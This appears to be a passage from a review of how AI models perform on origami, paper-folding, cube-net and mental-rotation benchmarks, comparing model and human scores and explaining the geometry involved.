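A second experiment tested the parts of the system separately. On familiar kinds of pattern, the language model alone proposed valid folds 70.8% of the time but completed only 22.2% of its sequences, while the full system completed 33.3%. On unfamiliar patterns, the language model alone completed 20.7% and the full system completed 27.7%.

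These results are hard to reconcile with the 89.1% in the main comparison, and Huang and colleagues do not explain the difference. The share of valid folds also fell to 64.2% in the full system, which is odd because that system discards invalid folds before acting. The system may count a step as invalid when it discards all eight candidates.

#### COrigami

Zahavy and colleagues first tested whether Gemini could write crease patterns without a solver. They fine-tuned a Gemini model on 400,000 artificial flat-foldable patterns. Its output improved quickly at first, but on patterns it had not seen, the share that could fold flat levelled off near 60%. They attribute the failures partly to length, since a detailed pattern can have thousands of creases and a single wrong number can make it impossible to fold.

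COrigami therefore has Gemini list the subject's parts, such as legs and a tail, with a length and direction for each. One solver assigns every part an area of the paper, and another computes the creases and their directions. Gemini then suggests folds that bend or narrow the parts, and a geometric program folds the result.

Of 560,000 attempts, 113,276 produced a usable stick figure. The first solver found a layout for 55.3% of these, and the second found a flat-foldable pattern for 79.2% of the layouts. After shaping and quality checks, 27,869 designs remained, or 5.0% of all attempts.

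The choice of solver made a large difference. Zahavy and colleagues also gave 66,036 stick figures to TreeMaker, an older origami design program, and it produced a valid pattern for only 1.1% of them. They note that TreeMaker normally relies on a person to make adjustments, a step their automated test left out. COrigami's success is therefore good evidence that Gemini can describe an animal as a set of connected parts, but the solvers produced the flat-foldable bases.

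Gemini also judges how closely the finished designs resemble their subjects. On a test set of 87 good and 152 bad examples, the version used for most of the scoring was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 63.6% for calling every example bad. A tournament that compared designs side by side reached 81.1%, and Zahavy and colleagues used it to choose the best designs.

#### FoldingAgent

Moriya and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 27 filmed sequences of simple origami, in which every fold is a flat fold along a single straight crease. They compared having the model write crease patterns directly with having it give commands to a simulator. For direct writing, the model received two video frames and the current crease pattern, and had to write the next one. Only 8% of these patterns compiled, compared with 96% in the full FoldingAgent system.

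The full system translates actions into creases and also checks the resulting folds. A second copy of Gemini compares the simulated paper with the video frame and reports any mismatch, and the main model can return to an earlier step and try again. In one sequence, the second copy approved a badly placed fold, but the main model detected a problem two frames later, went back and corrected it. Repeated checks and attempts make the system expensive, at an average of 140 queries and $8.90 per sequence.

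Like Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did poorly when they wrote crease patterns directly, succeeding on none of the five sequences in a smaller test. Inside FoldingAgent, GPT-5.5 succeeded on four and Claude Opus 4.8 on all five.

A model that fails to write a valid crease pattern may still recognise the fold it sees, because writing the pattern also requires exact coordinates for every new crease, including those in hidden layers. A fold command leaves those calculations to the simulator, so the 96% compilation rate is poor evidence that Gemini knows which patterns can fold flat.

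Moriya and colleagues also used ORIGAMISPACE's four similarity scores, but scored failures differently. They gave a pattern that didn't compile 0.2 for geometry, 0.2 for constraints and 0.3 for the final folded state, instead of leaving it out. Direct writing averaged exactly these values, so those three scores show almost nothing beyond the fact that most patterns failed. It still scored 0.76 for topological structure, which confirms that a pattern can be statistically similar to the right one and still be impossible to fold.

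The full system raised the topological score to 0.90 and the constraint score to 0.77. The score for the final folded state was only 0.39, not far above the 0.3 that a failed pattern receives. Nearly all of its patterns could be folded, but many evidently did not match the demonstrated model closely.

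## Folded paper with punched holes, and cubes folded from flat nets

In a hole-punching question, the model sees the folds and has to work out where the holes will be once the sheet is unfolded. It doesn't have to find the folds itself, as it would when writing a crease pattern. As in the original Paper Folding Test, the solver needs to know which parts of the sheet lie under the punch, but not the order of the layers.

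### Unfolding as repeated reflection

Take a square sheet with its lower-left corner at (0, 0) and its upper-right corner at (1, 1). Fold the lower-right triangle over the diagonal y = x onto the upper-left triangle. Then fold everything to the right of x = 1/2 over that line.

The first fold makes the paper two layers thick everywhere. In the second fold, the part that moves is smaller than the part it lands on, so it covers only the area above the line y = 1 − x. That area has four layers, and the remaining two thirds of the folded shape has two.

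Undoing the folds in reverse order shows where the holes are. Each step adds a mirror image of every hole, but only if there was paper at the image's position before the fold. Reflecting across x = 1/2 changes (x, y) to (1 − x, y), and reflecting across y = x swaps the two coordinates.

A punch at (0.1, 0.95) goes through four layers. Undoing the second fold adds a hole at (0.9, 0.95). Undoing the first adds the swapped versions of both, so the open sheet has four holes:

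(0.1, 0.95), (0.9, 0.95), (0.95, 0.1), (0.95, 0.9).

A punch at (0.1, 0.5) goes through only two layers. Its reflection across x = 1/2 is (0.9, 0.5), which is below the diagonal, where the first fold left no paper. Undoing the first fold adds a hole at (0.5, 0.1), so the open sheet has two holes.

A solver who doubles the number of holes at every fold would predict four holes for each punch, including false holes at (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) for the second. Doubling works only when each fold brings two equal halves together.

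Some tests contain only folds of that kind. *Mind the Gap* (2025) uses one or two folds through the centre, one to three holes and three answer options. According to Yilmaz and colleagues, it never combines a diagonal fold with a horizontal or vertical one, so doubling always gives the right number of holes. *SpatialScore* (2026) lists SRBench, the *Mind the Gap* dataset, among several that contain annotation errors or ambiguities, and shows a three-option hole-punching question as an example.

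### Listing every hole

MentalBlackboard, the open-ended benchmark by Yilmaz and colleagues, mixes diagonal folds with the other kinds. Its sheet is a four-by-four grid of squares, each split into two triangles, so a hole can be in any of 32 positions. A problem has up to four folds, or up to three folds with rotations of the whole sheet in between. The model must list the unfolding steps and every hole in the open sheet.

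The folds appear as text, as a series of images or as a video. In all three versions, the prompt states the shape, size and position of each punched hole. Yilmaz and colleagues added this information after a small trial in which models often misplaced the marks. In that trial, o3 correctly located only 25% of the marks in a series of images.

The table shows how often each model got every hole completely right. All five models date from 2024 or 2025.

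| Model (% of problems) | Text | Images | Images, ignoring direction | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 25.07 | 10.48 | 19.05 | 8.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 17.46 | 2.54 | 4.44 | 1.22 |
| Claude 4 | 12.38 | 0.95 | 2.86 | 1.56 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.17 | 0.32 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

o3 seems to do more than twice as well with text as with images, but the text version is easier. It leaves out direction, which is the way a hole such as a triangle or a letter points. When Yilmaz and colleagues ignored direction in the image answers too, o3's score rose to 19.05%, which removes more than half of the gap. Claude Opus 4.1 still did about four times as well with text, so for that model the format itself matters much more.

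Extra holes lower the benchmark's partial score. In the worked example, the solver who doubles would list four holes instead of two and score 2/4. A solver can also earn partial credit without unfolding anything, because the punched hole described in the prompt is always part of the answer. Listing only that hole would score 1/2 when the punch goes through two layers and 1/4 when it goes through four.

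LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, may have done something like this. It listed too few holes in every image problem and never got a whole answer right, yet its partial score was 18.60%, compared with 18.66% for GPT-5.1 and 29.41% for o3. Partial scores below about 20% are therefore weak evidence that a model can reflect a hole across a crease.

### Where the hole lists went wrong

In the video problems, o3 listed too many holes 32.56% of the time. Yilmaz and colleagues attribute about two fifths of these cases to ignoring the number of layers under the punch, the same mistake as in the worked example. This mistake typically happened when a horizontal or vertical fold followed a diagonal one. Claude Opus 4.1 also made it, and often unfolded the paper more times than it had been folded.

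Even single diagonal folds were difficult for the models. In the video version, o3 got 56.00% of single vertical folds and 40.91% of single horizontal folds completely right, but no diagonal ones. Its score for hole positions after a diagonal fold was 52.1%, about what it would get by repeating the punched holes from the prompt and misplacing all their reflections. Claude Opus 4.1 also got no diagonal folds completely right, although it named the correct unfolding step for 44.90% of them. The triangles are numbered row by row, which may add to the difficulty because a diagonal reflection turns rows into columns.

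Rotating the folded sheet lowered o3's scores further, to 16.67% for vertical folds and 10.71% for horizontal ones. If someone folds the top half of a sheet down and then turns the sheet 90 degrees anticlockwise, the flap lies on the right and opens towards the left. The prompt includes an instruction not to turn the sheet back, so a model that reverses the original fold would open the flap upwards and put the new holes in the wrong place.

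Folding the paper away from the viewer should not change where the holes appear, because they are reflected to the same positions whichever way the paper is folded over the crease. o3 did no worse with these folds, scoring 11.11% on 180 video problems.

### Human scores, planning and analogies

For comparison, 16 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing website, each answered one question of each type, with at most two folding or rotation steps. They got 12 out of 16 right (75%) in every format, but with so few answers, the true figure could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. On the same kinds of problems, o3 scored 40.56% with text, 21.69% with images and 16.66% with video, so it was probably well behind people despite this uncertainty.

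MentalBlackboard also has a planning task that reverses the question. The model sees the punched sheet unfolded and must choose a given number of folds and up to two holes that would produce it. Since different plans can give the same result, the benchmark's software carries out the model's plan and compares the resulting holes with those in the original sheet. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, solving 10% of the 400 problems, and o3 solved 9.5%. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 23% of the one-fold problems but none with four folds.

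Most failed plans produced too few holes. The number of layers was again one reason, since some models planned a punch where the paper was only one layer thick.

o3 did much better, at 71.6%, on 240 analogy questions. These show one complete example of folding, punching and unfolding, followed by a second example with the same folds and one change to the punched holes. If only the shape or size has changed, the model can copy the first result and substitute the new shape or size. A change of position or direction takes more work, but the first example still shows where the folds send a hole. o3's high score suggests that it could read many of the pictures and use the answer format, so neither problem fully explains its low scores on prediction.

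### Choosing the unfolded sheet

*Paper Folding Puzzles* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple choice instead. Its benchmark, presented at the AAAI conference, has 150,000 computer-generated questions, of which 3,000 form the test set. Three of its five tasks use flat paper, with up to three folds and four cut-out shapes. The sheet can be a square, a rectangle, a circle, a hexagon or a house shape. Wrong options are made by folding along a different line or by changing the number, size, shape or position of the cut-outs.

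SpatialViz-Bench has a similar paper-folding task. Wang and colleagues make the wrong options by adding, removing, moving or mirroring holes. Random guessing would score about 25%. All the models in this table date from 2025.

| Task | Best model | Score (%) | Humans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper Folding Puzzles: predict the cut-out sheet | Doubao 1.6 Flash and GLM-4.1V-10B | 41.67 | 72.64 |
| Paper Folding Puzzles: find the step that doesn't belong | o4-mini | 41.00 | 86.50 |
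| Paper Folding Puzzles: work out the folds from the cut-out sheet | o4-mini | 37.83 | 87.67 |
| SpatialViz-Bench: predict the punched sheet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.33 | 93.75 |

These scores are higher than most MentalBlackboard scores, but a random guesser gets a quarter of multiple-choice questions right and almost no open-ended ones. The best models scored clearly above chance and far below people.

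Zhou and colleagues also report that the strongest models did worse on the prediction task as the number of folds increased, as people did. Their figures support this only for people, whose accuracy fell from 85.25% with one fold to 67.50% with three. GLM-4.1V-10B's accuracy rose from 37.70% to 48.00%, and Doubao 1.6 Flash's rose from 40.98% to 43.50%. Both models did badly when only the corners were folded, scoring 21.79% and 28.21%, and people also found these questions hardest, at 60.30%.

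The gap between people and models in *Paper Folding Puzzles* comes partly from how Zhou and colleagues chose the questions. They removed those that people found too hard and deliberately favoured ones that were easy for people and difficult for models. The 20 people they tested were all science or engineering graduates. The gap would probably be smaller if a broader group answered a random sample of folding questions.

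In SpatialViz-Bench, extra folds and holes made the task harder for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It scored 57.5% at the easiest of three levels, 40.0% at the next and 32.5% at the hardest. Each level has only 40 questions, so the size of each drop is uncertain.

### How a flat net becomes a cube

A cube has 11 different nets, if nets that match after turning or flipping count as the same. The solver has to work out which faces of the folded cube are opposite, which ones touch and how each one is turned. Every fold is a right angle, and there are no layers to order.

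Here is one of the 11 nets:

```
  E
A B C D
    F
```

In a straight row, two squares with one square between them end up on opposite sides of the cube. A is therefore opposite C, and B is opposite D. The two remaining faces, E and F, must be opposite each other.

Other nets have no row longer than two or three squares:

```
A B
  C D
    E F
```

A solver can work this one out by imagining a cube rolling across the net. The cube starts on A and rolls right onto B, which brings the face opposite A to the cube's right side. It then rolls down the page onto C. The face opposite A stays on the right, so it lands on D when the cube rolls right again. By the same reasoning, B is opposite E, and C is opposite F.

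Software can apply the same idea to any net. A program by Wang and colleagues labels one square as the bottom of the cube and a neighbouring square as the right side, which determines the positions of the other four faces.

Knowing the opposite pairs is enough to reject a picture that shows two opposite faces at once, because the three faces visible around a corner all touch each other. Rejecting a mirror image also requires knowing the order of the faces around the corner. In the first net, B, C and E meet at a corner and, with the printed side of the paper on the outside, appear in the clockwise order E, C, B. A wrong option that swaps B and C still shows three faces that touch, but their clockwise order is E, B, C.

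Patterns on the faces also test orientation. An arrow on E that points towards B must still point towards B after folding. A wrong option can have every face in the right place with only this arrow turned.

SpatialViz-Bench uses all of these changes. When the model must match a cube to its net, the wrong nets swap two visible faces, exchange a visible face with its opposite or rotate a pattern. When it must match a net to a cube, the wrong cubes are mirror images of the right one. Some questions ask for the colour of the face opposite a given one, and the solver can answer these without picturing the finished cube.

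Zhou and colleagues combine the 11 nets with 30 surface patterns and 24 viewpoints (six choices of top face, with four ways to turn the cube for each). They make wrong cubes by swapping patterns and changing the viewpoint, but only the swap can make a cube wrong, because turning a cube doesn't change which faces it has or how they fit together.

### Cube nets were close to guesswork

| Task | Best model | Score (%) | Humans (%) |
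|---|---|---|---|
| Paper Folding Puzzles: net to cube | o4-mini (2025) | 30.33 | 82.67 |
| Paper Folding Puzzles: cube to net | o4-mini (2025) | 29.17 | 83.67 |
| SpatialViz-Bench: net to cube, or opposite face | Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 40.83 | 72.92 |
| SpatialViz-Bench: cube to net | o1 (2024) | 34.17 | 75.00 |

On two separate benchmarks, the best models scored only a little above chance on most cube tasks. The 29.17% score is not clear evidence of any ability. Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models on 600 questions of this kind, and if all 16 had guessed, the best would have scored at least that high about 15% of the time.

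Zhou and colleagues found that o4-mini usually recognised the symbols on the faces but confused neighbouring faces with opposite ones. They also expected a change of viewpoint to make the questions harder. Human accuracy fell from 85.00% to 80.33% with the change, but o4-mini scored 30.67% both with and without it. Because o4-mini was already nearly guessing, its score had little room to fall, so this result doesn't show that it could handle new viewpoints.

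In SpatialViz-Bench, the models' scores depended more on the type of pattern than on how complicated it looked. The net-to-cube task has plain colours at the first level, lines and other asymmetrical patterns at the second, and coloured dots on a three-by-three grid at the third. People's scores fell from 81.25% to 75.00% and then 62.50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 45.0%, 10.0% and 35.0%, and o1 scored 42.5%, 12.5% and 25.0%.

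Wang and colleagues concluded from the models' written reasoning that dots were easier because the models could describe a grid of dots in words, row by row, while line patterns were harder to describe. A random guesser would score 10.0% or lower on 40 questions less than 2% of the time, which suggests that the model's 10.0% wasn't just unlucky guessing. The model may have tended to choose the mirror-image options.

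### SpatialViz-Bench as a whole

Three of the 12 tasks in SpatialViz-Bench involve folding. Wang and colleagues presented the benchmark, which has 1,180 questions on four abilities, at the ICLR conference in 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest total score of any model tested, 44.66%, followed by o1 with 41.36%. People scored 82.46%.

| Ability | Tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Humans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
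| Mental rotation | Turned patterns, turned cube stacks, views of an object from different sides | 44.23 | 85.56 |
| Mental folding | Punched paper, cube to net, net to cube | 35.00 | 80.56 |
| Inferring the inside of a solid | Cross-sections, counting cubes, fitting parts together | 42.19 | 75.42 |
| Imagining moving parts | Arrows, falling blocks, machines | 62.92 | 88.33 |

Folding was Gemini 2.5 Pro's weakest area. A single task, in which arrows move around a small grid according to written rules, raised its total a good deal. The model got 95% of those questions right, compared with 90% for people. Without them, its total would be 41.0%.

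The human scores come from eight graduate students in mechanical engineering and computer science, who each answered 72 questions. They had unlimited time but no scratch paper, while the models could write out their reasoning. Most people would probably score lower than this group.

Wang and colleagues also gave the questions to a language model that couldn't see the images. It scored 25.86%, almost the same as random guessing, so the wording of the questions provides few clues to the answers. Asking models to write out their reasoning raised the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) from 26.86% to 32.54% but lowered the scores of several open models, including that of Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct (2025), which fell from 32.37% to 23.90%.

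A later evaluation included GPT-5, released in August 2025. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*, gave it 34.80 on SpatialViz-Bench, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 30.05. These numbers look lower than the original ones because Cai and colleagues use a scale on which guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100. With a chance level of 25%, the conversion is

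ordinary score = 25 + 0.75 × adjusted score.

GPT-5's result therefore corresponds to about 51% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to about 48%. The human score of 76.59 on the adjusted scale converts back to 82.4%, matching the original figure. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about three points higher than it did originally, possibly because Cai and colleagues used a different prompt. GPT-5 leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 3.6 points, only slightly more than that gain.

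None of the scores on these three benchmarks come from a 2026 model. Hole-punching questions require the same kind of tracking as *MindTopo*'s point-matching questions, on which GPT-6 Astra far outscored every other model tested. Scores from 2024 and 2025 models may therefore greatly understate what the newest models can do.

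## Rotated objects and their mirror images

In a net question, a wrong cube can have every face beside the right neighbours and still be the mirror image of the correct cube. Many rotation tests, including Shepard and Metzler's, test the ability to tell a rotated object from its mirror image.

### Left-handed and right-handed figures

Suppose a block figure has three arms that meet at a corner cube and point along the x, y and z axes, with lengths of four, three and two cubes. Its mirror image has the same parts, lengths and angles, but no rotation makes the two figures match. If the solver turns the mirror image until its longest and shortest arms line up with the original's, the middle arm points the opposite way. An object like this is chiral, and its two forms are left-handed and right-handed, like a pair of gloves.

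A number called the determinant tells the two forms apart. Let a, b and c be the directions of the long, middle and short arms, each written as three coordinates. The determinant is

a₁(b₂c₃ − b₃c₂) − a₂(b₁c₃ − b₃c₁) + a₃(b₁c₂ − b₂c₁).

The original's arms point along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the determinant of these three vectors is +1. A mirror that reverses the x direction changes the long arm to (−1, 0, 0), which makes the determinant −1.

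Turning the figures doesn't change these signs. For example, a quarter turn about the z axis sends (x, y, z) to (−y, x, z). The original's arms then point along (0, 1, 0), (−1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the determinant is still +1. For the mirror image, it is still −1. The same holds for any turn, because the determinant of three perpendicular unit vectors can only be +1 or −1, and a smooth turn can't make it jump from one to the other.

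The test designer can use any mirror, because reflecting an object in any plane gives the same result as reversing all three of its coordinates, apart from a rotation (*Cross-Chirality Generalization by Axial Vectors for Hetero-Chiral Protein-Peptide Interaction Design*, 2026).

A solver who has the coordinates can tell whether two objects are the same or mirror images with one short calculation, without picturing them. *All that structure matches does not glitter* (2025), which is about computer-generated crystals, uses this method to separate the two forms. Its software accepts a match only if the matrix that aligns the structures has a positive determinant.

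A drawing doesn't supply the coordinates, however. If a solver mistakes an arm pointing towards the viewer for one pointing away, the reversed direction changes the sign of the determinant and makes the answer wrong.

The figure also has to be chiral. If all three arms were the same length, the solver could rotate the mirror image to match the original, and "same" would always be correct. A flat figure has the same problem, because turning it over produces its mirror image.

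Mirror images make a test much harder to pass by recognition alone. *Re-assessing the evidence for mental rotation abilities in children using computational models* (2025) tested a simple program that recognises whether a change in appearance looks like a rotation. The program was highly accurate at most angles with everyday objects, but it failed above 10° with Shepard and Metzler's block figures and mirror-image alternatives. Both the objects and the alternatives differed between these tests, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed.

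### Response time and the angle of rotation

Shepard and Metzler found that response time for matching pairs rose in a straight line with the angle between the two objects. They estimated that people rotated the objects at about 60° per second, so a half turn added about three seconds. Turns in depth took no longer than turns in the plane of the picture.

Psychologists took this as evidence that people turn a mental image of one object at a steady speed until it lines up with the other, then compare them. The determinant calculation takes the same time at 10° as at 170°, so people probably weren't using anything like it. The result for turns in depth also suggests that they imagined turning a three-dimensional object instead of the flat drawing.

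The straight-line relationship between angle and response time is weaker evidence that the mental image resembles a picture, because someone who updated a list of coordinates a few degrees at a time would also take longer for a larger angle.

### Whether models show a similar pattern

Researchers have mostly looked for a similar pattern in models' accuracy. In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) showed people and models pairs of letters at 36 relative angles. One letter was either a rotated copy of the other or a rotated mirror image. Flat letters work in this test because the rotations stay in the plane of the picture.

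As the angle grew, people took longer and became somewhat less accurate. The models' accuracy fell more steeply, especially beyond 75°. Human response time and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.88, where −1 would mean that one falls in a straight line as the other rises, but this is based on only ten angles from 0° to 90°.

Budny and colleagues conclude that the models lack a visual form of step-by-step processing. The fall in accuracy doesn't show that the models were rotating anything. A letter turned by 10° looks much like the original, so a model that compares overall appearance could do well when the angle is small and guess when it is large. On harder trials, with angles from 90° to 270°, models without image tools scored between 47% and 49%, about what guessing would give.

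| Letter test (% correct) | All angles | Harder trials, 90° to 270° |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 50 |
| Four models, answer only | 56.7 | 47.8 |
| The same models, with written reasoning | 56.9 | 47.3 |
| o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 | 58.1 | 48.4 |
| o3 with image tools | not tested | 88.8 |
| People | 79.6 | 75.2 |

The four models in the first two rows were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5-VL, all from 2024 or 2025. Written reasoning made almost no difference to their results. o3, a 2025 model, beat people on the harder trials when it could crop and rotate the images with software. It could evidently tell a letter from its mirror image once the software had rotated the image.

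Block figures seem harder than letters to turn usefully, even with a tool. In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026), a model could rotate a block figure and look at the result, but it never steered the figure towards the target. It often turned it the wrong way, even when the figure was already close. A block figure can turn about three axes and has no natural upright position, while a letter has a familiar one and needs only one turn in the plane of the picture.

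Vision encoders also do worse as the angle of rotation grows. In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on the encoders' output to distinguish rotated block figures from mirrored ones. When the two views were at the same height, every encoder in their main comparison contained useful information in at least one layer. When the rotations were unrestricted, only the largest version of DINOv3 did, and only in a few of its later layers.

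Mason and colleagues compare this decline with human response times, which are a different measure. An encoder passes every image through the same number of layers, so it can't spend longer on a larger rotation. The classifier learned from thousands of labelled pairs, so its success shows that the information is present in the encoder but doesn't show that a vision-language model would use it.

Other studies found different relationships between angle and accuracy. In *Decoupling the components of geometric understanding in Vision Language Models* (2025), a Gemini model did almost as well as people when shapes were turned by 90°, but worse at other angles. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) tested a related skill, judging a scene from another figure's position. On questions about what the figure could see, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 40% at small angles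 to 75% at large ones. GPT-4o and o4-mini did worst at intermediate angles.

These results may be irregular partly because models are poor at judging how far an object has turned. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rotated, but How Far?* with photographs of 73 products on a turntable. GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, was right 97.9% of the time about whether a product had turned, but only 53.1% of the time when classifying the turn as small, medium or large. On the classification task, guessing would be right 33.3% of the time, and people were right 88.9% of the time.

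Wang, Cai and colleagues also asked for the exact angle, which had nine possible values. Three open models chose 0°, 90° or 180° in at least 91.8% of their answers, and even more often without the pictures. People were right only 56.5% of the time, but their mistakes were usually small, such as confusing 30° with 45°. Turning an image until it matches requires some sense of how much rotation remains, and these models' answers show little sign of that.

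The closest equivalent to human response time might be the amount of reasoning a model writes. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that one model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote more on questions that took people longer, after accounting for question length. Those questions involved finding the best explanation, not rotating objects. Budny and colleagues report their reasoning models' accuracy but not whether the models wrote more for larger angles. So there is no good evidence yet that vision-language models show the human pattern.

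*A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025) describes a network that works more like how people are thought to rotate objects mentally. It chooses a rotation, applies it to an internal three-dimensional representation and compares the objects again. The number of rotations could serve as a measure of response time.

### Scores with and without mirror images

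Three benchmarks give scores for both people and models on rotation questions, but only two of them use mirror images as wrong answers.

*Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, April 2026) presents eight visual tasks. The rotation task has 100 questions. Each shows a figure made of cubes above four candidates, and the solver must find the candidate that is a correct rotation of the figure.

*Spatial CAPTCHA* (Kharlamova, He and colleagues, October 2025) is a benchmark of questions that a website could use to tell people from automated programs. Its rotation questions use flat shapes, solids and block assemblies, and the wrong answers include mirror images and objects at slightly different angles. An object at a different angle is still the same object, so it is wrong only if the question specifies the rotation.

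*LEGO-Puzzles* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) has two rotation tasks with 100 questions each. In one, the solver estimates the angle between two pictures of the same LEGO object. In the other, the solver decides whether a piece needs turning before it can be attached. Neither task requires the solver to tell an object from its mirror image.

| Task (% correct) | Guessing | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best model tested | People |
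|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind's Eye: find the rotated figure | 25.0 | 32.7 | 35.6 | 35.8 (LLaVA-1.6 7B) | 81.0 |
| Spatial CAPTCHA: rotation questions | 16.7 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 31.6 (o4-mini) | 89.6 |
| LEGO-Puzzles: estimate the angle | 25.0 | 41.0 | 65.0 | 72.0 (GPT-5) | 95.0 |
| LEGO-Puzzles: does the piece need turning? | 50.0 | 51.0 | 64.0 | 65.0 (Qwen3-VL-32B) | 100.0 |

All the models in the table date from 2024 or 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 14 on Mind's Eye, 17 on Spatial CAPTCHA and 53 on the LEGO angle task when results are adjusted so that guessing scores 0, as in the later SpatialViz-Bench evaluation. These scores are consistent with mirror images making rotation questions much harder for models. But the LEGO task also differs from the other two in its objects and in what it asks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of mirror images.

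In the LEGO tests, a model could also do well on one rotation task and badly on another. GPT-5 estimated angles better than any other model but scored only 55% at judging whether a piece needed turning. Tang and colleagues calculate that a model needs 59% on that task to show it is doing better than guessing.

For 100 questions with four options, the threshold for doing better than guessing is 33%. Only two of the 18 models in Mind's Eye passed it, LLaVA-1.6 7B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. o3 scored 25.1%. LLaVA-1.6 7B came first, but it is a small open model that did poorly on several of the other tasks, so luck probably contributed to its result.

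In Mind's Eye, Sinha and colleagues found that the models' errors were spread about evenly over the three wrong options. This suggests that handedness was not the models' only problem, because a model that recognised the shape but couldn't tell left from right should mostly choose the wrong option that looks most like the correct one. People's errors leaned towards this look-alike, although the evidence for this was weak.

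More complicated rotations didn't clearly make the task harder for models either. In a separate analysis, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters scored 29.9% when the figure turned about one axis and 38.9% when it turned about all three. Only 36 questions used three axes, so the difference may be due to chance.

Sinha and colleagues also report that human accuracy fell sharply from easy to hard questions while model accuracy stayed flat. They defined difficulty by how many people answered each question correctly, which guarantees that people do worse on the hard ones. The flat model accuracy shows only that the models' successes had little to do with which questions people found hard, though the researchers take the results to mean that models lack the basic mental operations.

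The human scores are based on small samples or unusual scoring rules. In Mind's Eye, people answered questions from a pool of 20, while the models answered all 100. The LEGO scores come from 30 experts and 20 questions per task. GPT-5 scored 80% on the same 20 angle questions, 15 points below people.

In Spatial CAPTCHA, Kharlamova and colleagues counted a question as solved if at least two people chose the right answer. If ten people guessed on a question with six options, at least two would be right about half the time. The 89.6% is therefore not a typical person's accuracy. The paper also gives the overall human score as 89.5% in one table and 99.8% in another.

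A model can also fail rotation questions by rejecting true rotations. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) showed models two characters and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. The wrong pairs contained different characters. As with the wrong pictures in GamiBench's viewpoint measure, models could reject them without detecting a mirror image. Models nearly always rejected the wrong pairs, but GPT-5.2 accepted only 53.42% of the true rotations in the Times New Roman typeface. It accepted 70.19% with Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets.

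Models also have trouble identifying the direction of a rotation, which a mirror reverses. In *RotBench* (2025), they had to identify whether a photograph was rotated 90° clockwise or anticlockwise, and they tended to answer anticlockwise when uncertain.

### Matching flat views to a solid object

Engineers and architects often describe a solid with orthographic views, which are flat drawings without perspective from the front, the side and above. A single view doesn't show depth. Reversing the depth of every part of an object produces its mirror image but doesn't change its outline from the front, so a solver needs at least one more view to work out the object's handedness.

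In *RoTA-Bench* (2026), a model turns a three-dimensional object until its silhouette matches a target. The task requires controlled rotation, but a single silhouette isn't enough to tell an object from its mirror image. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) includes a task that gives more information about depth. The model sees an object from two angles and chooses which of three flat views belongs to it.

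Models can answer spatial questions much more accurately when given descriptions of flat views. *3ViewSense* (2026) tested models on questions about objects in a single picture, then added a description of the front, left and top views. Accuracy rose from 68.2% to 88.9% for GPT-5 and from 57.4% to 93.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both 2025 models. Much of their difficulty may therefore lie in working out the arrangement from one picture. However, the added views can also show parts hidden in the picture, so the gain doesn't come only from a clearer format.

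Counting blocks stayed difficult even with the description, with GPT-5 scoring 28.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scoring 46.0%. The task that *Spatial-IQ* (Rim, Long and colleagues, 2026) calls mental rotation also depends on hidden objects. The solver counts the objects that are visible now but would be hidden after a turn of 90° or 180°. This requires imagining another view, but not telling an object from its mirror image.

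Matching two flat views is difficult even when a model can read each one. *CrossProjection* (2026) tested 22 models on architectural drawings. The best model could redraw 98 of 100 marked boxes but located only 59 of the corresponding regions in another view. Redrawing a box only requires copying its position, but to find the corresponding region, the model has to work out where that part of the building is in three dimensions.

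## Right answers reached without working out the fold

A model can sometimes choose the right picture without working out any of the folds. It may pick an outline just because it roughly resembles the creases. Pattern matching here means choosing an answer because it looks like something in the question or in the training data. Spatial understanding means tracking where an object's parts go well enough to work out the result.

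A model can answer an easy question correctly through spatial reasoning or through a shortcut, so researchers have to change the question until the two methods should produce different scores. Only a model that reasons spatially should still score well when the wrong options differ from the right one by a single fold, when the picture shows the object from another side, when the shape is new to the model, or when the pattern is impossible, so the best-looking match is wrong.

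*GamiBench* covers two of these changes. GPT-5 (2025) lost about a third of its correct answers when the viewpoint changed, even though the wrong pictures stayed the same, and most models rarely recognised impossible patterns. It is harder to guarantee that a shape is new to a model, because companies rarely publish their training data. *OrigamiBench* contains 80 random folding sequences that no model is likely to have seen, but its published scores combine them with sequences from other sources. It contributes mainly to the remaining change, which is making the wrong options closely resemble the right one.

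### The same question with closer wrong answers

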